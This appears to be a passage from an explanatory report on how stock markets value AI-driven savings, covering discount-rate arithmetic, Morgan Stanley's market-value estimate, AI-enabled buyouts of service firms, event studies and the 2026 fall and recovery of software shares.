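The form of the agreement probably matters more than workers' bargaining power. If workers receive a share of net profit, nearly every good project is still worth doing, but a fixed staffing level can remove the whole reason for a project. A firm loses most when it can't predict what its workers will demand, because it may then give up a project that would have benefited both sides. Researchers could help test this by comparing AI spending and profits at US firms where workers narrowly voted for a union with those at firms where they narrowly voted against one.

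## How stock market valuations change what a gain is worth

A firm's owners keep whatever part of a saving doesn't go to customers, suppliers or staff. If the firm is listed on a stock market, they can sell their shares now, and with them their claim on future savings, instead of waiting for the money. Two firms that each save $1 million a year can gain very different amounts of market value, depending mainly on how long investors expect the saving to last and whether they expect it to grow.

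### The value of saving 1 a year

Investors pay less for a dollar they will receive later. If they require a yearly return of r, called the discount rate, they divide next year's earnings by 1 + r, the following year's by (1 + r)², and so on. When after-tax earnings start at E and grow at a constant rate g, these amounts add up to

value = E / (r − g),

as long as g is lower than r. Shrinking earnings have a negative g. The table uses a discount rate of 8%.

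| What happens to a saving of 1 a year | Value today |
|---|---|
| It grows 4% a year | 25 |
| It stays the same forever | 12.5 |
| It stays the same for five years, then disappears | 4.0 |
| Rivals erode it by 20% a year | 3.6 |

The first-year accounts would look the same in all four cases, but the saving that grows is worth seven times as much as the one that rivals erode.

The common shortcut of multiplying a saving by the firm's current valuation multiple overstates the saving's value if the saving grows more slowly than the multiple implies. The example firm from the first section earns 10 a year and is worth 200, a multiple of 20. If we treat its profit as after tax, that multiple fits a growth rate of 3%. In Case A, AI adds 1.5 a year to profit, so the shortcut gives an extra 30 of market value. The saving is worth only 18.8 if it stays at 1.5 forever, and 5.4 if rivals erode it by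 20% a year.

In the last two cases the firm's multiple falls, to 19.0 and 17.9, even though its owners are better off. BCG tells executives that if their company's multiple has shrunk relative to its sector, investors see the company as a loser from AI. That may be true, but a company with a large temporary saving would show the same pattern.

The shortcut works when the saving grows with the business. If AI saves an online shop $2 on each order, the total saving rises with the number of orders, so the same saving per order is worth more in a growing sector than in a shrinking one. But closing an office saves only that office's rent, however fast sales grow afterwards.

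Interest rates also affect what a gain is worth. If the discount rate falls from 8% to 7%, the value of the saving that grows 4% a year rises from 25 to 33, while the value of the one that rivals erode barely changes. A company's AI project can therefore appear to gain a third in value even though nothing in the company has changed.

### Morgan Stanley's $13 trillion to $16 trillion

Morgan Stanley's *AI Could Affect 90% of Occupations* (2025) contains the best-known estimate of what AI could add to share prices. The investment bank estimates that full adoption would bring S&P 500 companies a net benefit of $920 billion a year, with $490 billion coming from software agents and $430 billion from robots. It calculates that this would add $13 trillion to $16 trillion to the companies' market value, or 24% to 29% of the index's value at the time.

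Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *The AI revolution will cut nearly $1 trillion a year* that the yearly benefit equals about 28% of the companies' forecast pretax earnings for 2026. If a 28% increase in earnings adds 24% to 29% to market value, the new earnings are valued at roughly the same multiple as the existing ones. The estimate therefore implies that savings from AI will last and grow about as well as the rest of the companies' business.

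The next table shows how much depends on that. The last two rows deduct US federal corporate tax at 21% and use a discount rate of 8%. Morgan Stanley expects full adoption to take "many years", so the last column assumes ten years.

| Assumption about the $920 billion | Value once companies achieve it | Value today if that takes ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley's estimate | $13–16 trillion | $6.0–7.4 trillion |
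| The benefit stays the same forever | $9.1 trillion | $4.2 trillion |
| Rivals erode it by 20% a year | $2.6 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

Even the smallest figure is a lot of money, but it is less than a tenth of the headline estimate.

The sector estimates need even more care. Morgan Stanley expects the benefit to exceed 100% of forecast 2026 earnings in food and household retail, real estate management and transport. It expects the smallest benefit in semiconductors and computer hardware, where labour costs are low relative to earnings. Retailers rank high largely because their profits are thin, like those of the grocery chain described earlier.

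BCG also expects shoppers to end up with almost all of the gain in retail. Suppose a retailer is valued at 20 times its earnings and AI doubles those earnings. At the same multiple, its market value would double. But if rivals eroded the gain by 20% a year, the retailer's value would rise by only 18%. Investors who rank sectors by potential savings could therefore buy shares in the companies least able to keep those savings.

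Morgan Stanley addresses this more in its newer work. Its strategist Michael Wilson expects AI adoption to add about one percentage point to net profit margins by 2027, according to 金融界's *人工智能从试验走向创造价值 摩根士丹利看好AI采用者的盈利前景* (2026). That would raise the example firm's profit by 10%. Forecasts have improved most for companies with at least average pricing power and for which AI is central to the case for owning the shares.

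Share analysts in general seem less sure that the gains will continue. Byrd, Weaver and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping AI's Rate of Change* that operating margins at companies Morgan Stanley classes as AI adopters rose by 3.1 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, twice the rise for companies worldwide. Analysts expect another 2.3 points in 2026 but only 0.9 in 2027, when they expect 1.3 for companies worldwide. Byrd and colleagues think the 2027 forecast is too cautious, but it would also make sense if analysts expect competitors to catch up. The past gains are hard to attribute to the use of AI, because some of these companies also sell it.

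#### Counting the same gain twice

Investors have already paid heavily for the expected profits of companies that sell AI. Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026) estimates that companies connected with AI gained about $27 trillion in market value between November 2022 and July 2026. The bank's baseline estimate of the present value of all the extra profit that US companies will earn from AI is only about $9 trillion.

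Some of the $27 trillion reflects the largest cloud companies' other businesses rather than AI. Goldman Sachs can also narrow the gap by assuming faster adoption or larger productivity gains. But its most plausible explanations for such high stock prices require AI companies to keep an unusually large share of the gains, which would leave less for their customers. An investor who values AI companies on that assumption can't also count the whole saving as profit for their customers.

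The bond investor PIMCO similarly estimated in 2025 that $200 billion of spending on servers could serve 4.9 billion monthly users. At $20 a month each, those users would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year. If that money came only from lower labour costs, labour's share of US national income would have to fall by four percentage points, almost as much as it did between 2000 and 2010, when manufacturing moved abroad. PIMCO concludes that stock prices reflect an expectation that AI will also create valuable new products. Firms that use AI could also gain more from new products than from cutting costs, because sales of a successful product can keep growing, while a cost can't fall below zero.

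### Buying service firms and adding AI

Some investors, including the US venture capital firm General Catalyst, buy ordinary service businesses, such as accounting practices or call centres, and automate much of the work. They hope a later buyer will value the business at the higher multiple of a software company.

Suppose an investor pays $12 million for an accounting practice that earns $2 million a year, a multiple of 6. The investor spends another $2 million on AI, which raises yearly earnings to $3 million. The table leaves out the earnings the investor collects before selling.

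| Outcome | Yearly earnings at sale | Multiple at sale | Sale price | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI works, multiple stays the same | $3 million | 6 | $18 million | +$4 million |
| AI works, buyer pays a software multiple | $3 million | 15 | $45 million | +$31 million |
| As above, but software multiples fall by 26% first | $3 million | 11.1 | $33 million | +$19 million |
| Rivals catch up, multiple stays the same | $2 million | 6 | $12 million | −$2 million |

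In the second outcome, the saving from AI accounts for only $4 million of the gain, and the higher multiple accounts for the other $27 million. If a buyer of small businesses requires a 12% return, a multiple of 6 implies that earnings will shrink by almost 5% a year, and a multiple of 15 implies that they will grow by more than 5%. A one-time cost cut doesn't produce that change in growth.

Software companies earned high multiples because they could serve another customer at very little cost. An accounting practice could also earn a high multiple if AI let it take on many more clients with the same staff, but it probably won't if an accountant still has to check and sign each set of accounts. Its rivals can also buy the same AI, which may limit any advantage it gains.

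A higher sale price also wouldn't show that AI had worked. Investors who merge ten small practices can often sell the group at a higher multiple of earnings than any one practice would get, because the group depends less on a single owner or client. A fair test would compare these deals with similar mergers that didn't involve AI, and would report earnings and the multiple separately, since neither can be worked out from hours saved.

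### How investors reacted to ChatGPT

Researchers can also infer what investors expect from share prices, using event studies that compare how different shares move after a piece of news. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) applies this method to the release of ChatGPT. It measures each US company's exposure to generative AI by the jobs its staff do. Over the ten trading days after the release, shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than those in the least exposed, or roughly 4 percentage points in total.

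A 4% rise in the example firm's share price would increase its market value by 8. That would be a fair price for a saving that starts at 0.32 a year and grows by 4% annually, one that stays at 0.64 a year forever, or one that starts at 2.24 and shrinks by 20% a year. The first saving starts at 3% of the firm's profit and the last at 22%, so the same rise in price is consistent with a small lasting gain or a large one that fades.

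Other news can also move share prices. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chair of the US Federal Reserve signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly. Such news usually raises the share prices of companies that expect most of their profits far in the future, and many of these companies employ a lot of programmers and other office staff. Researchers can adjust for how each share usually responds to the market, but two weeks is a short time to separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of the interest rate news.

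Later events suggest that the early result may not last. During Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023, investors seemed to think that access to AI was good for exposed companies. By early 2026, they were selling shares in software, outsourcing and professional services companies because of their exposure to AI. AI could do at least as much work as before, but investors had become less confident that the companies doing that work would keep the gain.

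### AI patents outside the technology sector

A patent gives a company some protection against copying, so the gain from a patented use of AI should last longer than the gain from a subscription. *The Value of AI Innovations in non-IT Firms* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studied US patents that companies outside information technology received between 2001 and 2023. The share of these companies' innovations that involved AI rose from 7% to 23% over those years. The paper uses estimates of what each patent was worth to investors on the day the patent office granted it.

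AI patents were worth about 6% more than other patents of the same class in the same industry group. If an ordinary patent adds $10 million to a company's value, an AI patent adds about $10.6 million. Chen and colleagues still found a modest premium when they compared patents that the same company received in the same year, so it doesn't arise only because better companies patent AI. A 6% premium is small for a technology that investors supposedly expect to transform these industries.

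A breakthrough by outside computer science researchers made companies' AI patents more valuable. In 2012, a program called AlexNet greatly improved computers' ability to recognise images. Afterwards, the value of AI patents rose by 32% at companies whose work had the most potential for AI. This fits the Chinese evidence that a company gains more from AI once its field is ready for it.

Companies that patented more AI also had higher gross margins, more revenue per employee and a larger market share over the next one to three years. Companies that began patenting AI tended to have a smaller market share than others beforehand, and in highly concentrated industries, more AI patenting was followed by a fall in concentration two to three years later. Investors seem to have been right to expect a gain from AI patenting. But a small and shrinking group of companies holds most of these patents,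 and they already had many software and other patents, so their results are a poor guide to what investors would pay for a company that only uses someone else's AI.

### The 2026 fall in software shares

Software shares fell sharply in early 2026 as investors worried about AI. An index of US software and services shares lost more than 26% between late January and its low in April, according to Jose (2026), *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*. BCG estimates that older business software companies lost about $2 trillion in market value. Investors feared that customers would use AI to build their own programs, and that companies with fewer employees would buy fewer software licences, since suppliers usually charge per user.

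These fears applied even to software companies that used AI well. Suppose a software company has revenue of 100 and costs of 80, and AI cuts the cost of producing the same software to 70. If AI also lets customers write their own version, the company may have to cut its prices by 20% to keep them, and its profit would fall from 20 to 10. Investors can therefore have good reason to value a company's shares less even though AI has made it more productive.

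The fall also didn't require an immediate drop in profits. At a discount rate of 8%, earnings that grow 4% a year indefinitely are worth 25 times their current level. If investors lower their growth forecast from 4% to 2.6%, that value falls by 26%. Investors couldn't confirm or rule out such a small change in growth from a few months of any company's accounts.

On 12 February, freight shares fell after a former karaoke company with a market value of only $6 million promoted its AI system for logistics, according to Bloomberg's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’* (2026). An index of US trucking shares fell by 6.6%. The freight broker C.H. Robinson fell by a record 24% before closing down 15%, and the Swiss company Kuehne + Nagel lost 13%, according to SupplyChainBrain's article of the same title. Investors had recently regarded freight brokers as winners from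 AI (Root, 2026, *Freight Brokers Are the Latest AI Victims. These Other Stocks Look Safe*). One announcement from a tiny competitor seems unlikely to have contained enough information to justify the change.

In February, Byrd and colleagues called the selling "broad and largely indiscriminate". Software shares soon recovered much of their loss. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* that a fund of US software shares rose 41% between 13 April and 12 October, compared with 13% for the S&P 500. The fund was still slightly lower than a year earlier.

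#### Did higher earnings cause the recovery?

Jose attributes the recovery to better earnings. Analysts raised their forecast for growth in software companies' 2026 earnings from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% in early October. Ehsan thinks investors were mostly paying a higher multiple for similar earnings.

The figures support Ehsan's view. Raising the growth forecast from 13.8% to 20.6% increases expected 2026 earnings by only about 6% (1.206 / 1.138 ≈ 1.06). For the price to rise 41%, the multiple on those earnings would have to rise by about a third. By October, investors were also looking half a year further ahead, which might add 10% to the earnings they were paying for. Even with that addition, the multiple must have risen by about a fifth. The comparison is approximate because the fund and the index contain different companies.

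A higher multiple may be justified if it only reverses an excessive fall. In *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, Henriques (2026) calls the selling a misguided panic. *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026), an account of Goldman Sachs research, also reports that the sector's revenue growth sped up slightly during 2026, although some customers, including Starbucks, were building their own tools.

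The recovery doesn't prove the pessimists wrong, either. Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong*, argues that they were early. He expects AI companies to first replace programs that one person can drop without asking anyone, and to take over large company systems one task at a time. One strategist told Jose that the test may come in the second half of 2027, when more computing capacity could make AI coding a bigger threat. Software companies' renewal rates, prices and number of paying users show what customers did, so they will be better evidence than share prices.

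Investors can also change their minds again before then. In early October, an index of chipmakers was up 87.5% for the year and software was up 5%. By late November, software and chip shares had performed about equally well since January (هيربرت, 2026, *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*). The two reports may not use the same indices, however.

### Do investors reward firms for using AI?

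We have less evidence about companies that simply use AI, although there are far more of them. Byrd and colleagues report that adopters for which AI is significant have outperformed by 19% those for which it is insignificant. Among companies threatened by AI, those for which the threat is central have done 44% worse than those for which it is moderate.

These figures probably overstate how well investors can identify winners. Morgan Stanley's analysts updated their classification in December 2025, but the price comparison begins in December 2023, and an analyst may well find AI more significant at a company whose shares have already risen. A better test would classify the companies first and then track their shares. The bank also discloses that it does business with companies it covers, and many of them want investors to see them as winners from AI.

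Portfolios chosen in advance have given mixed results. Goldman Sachs selected companies it expected to benefit most from AI productivity, and iTiger's *Goldman Sachs Unveils "Most Important Trade for 2026"* reports that the group had lagged the market for the year to date. In July 2026, Bank of America's similar group was ahead of the large cloud companies for the year. Beating those companies over a few months is weak evidence that AI investment pays off, because the comparison also depends on how investors feel about spending on data centres.

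More companies are giving investors figures on AI's effects, but the banks count them differently. Zentner and Wolfe (2026), in *Why the biggest AI opportunity is still ahead*, report that about 25% of S&P 500 companies had cited at least one measurable effect of AI by July, up from 15% in the third quarter of 2025. Goldman Sachs found that only 11% quantified AI's effect on productivity in a specific use during their second-quarter earnings calls, and only 2% quantified its effect on earnings. Companies that gave productivity figures had no statistically significant advantage in earnings growth over the others.

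For most companies, the gain may be too small to see in a share price. In data from the payments firm Ramp, the median US company was spending $12 per employee a month on AI by July. By the estimate in an earlier section, the average gain among AI users would save the example firm about $160,000 a year. If the saving lasted forever and the firm kept all of it, it would be worth $2 million, or 1% of the firm's market value, and many shares move by that much on an ordinary day.
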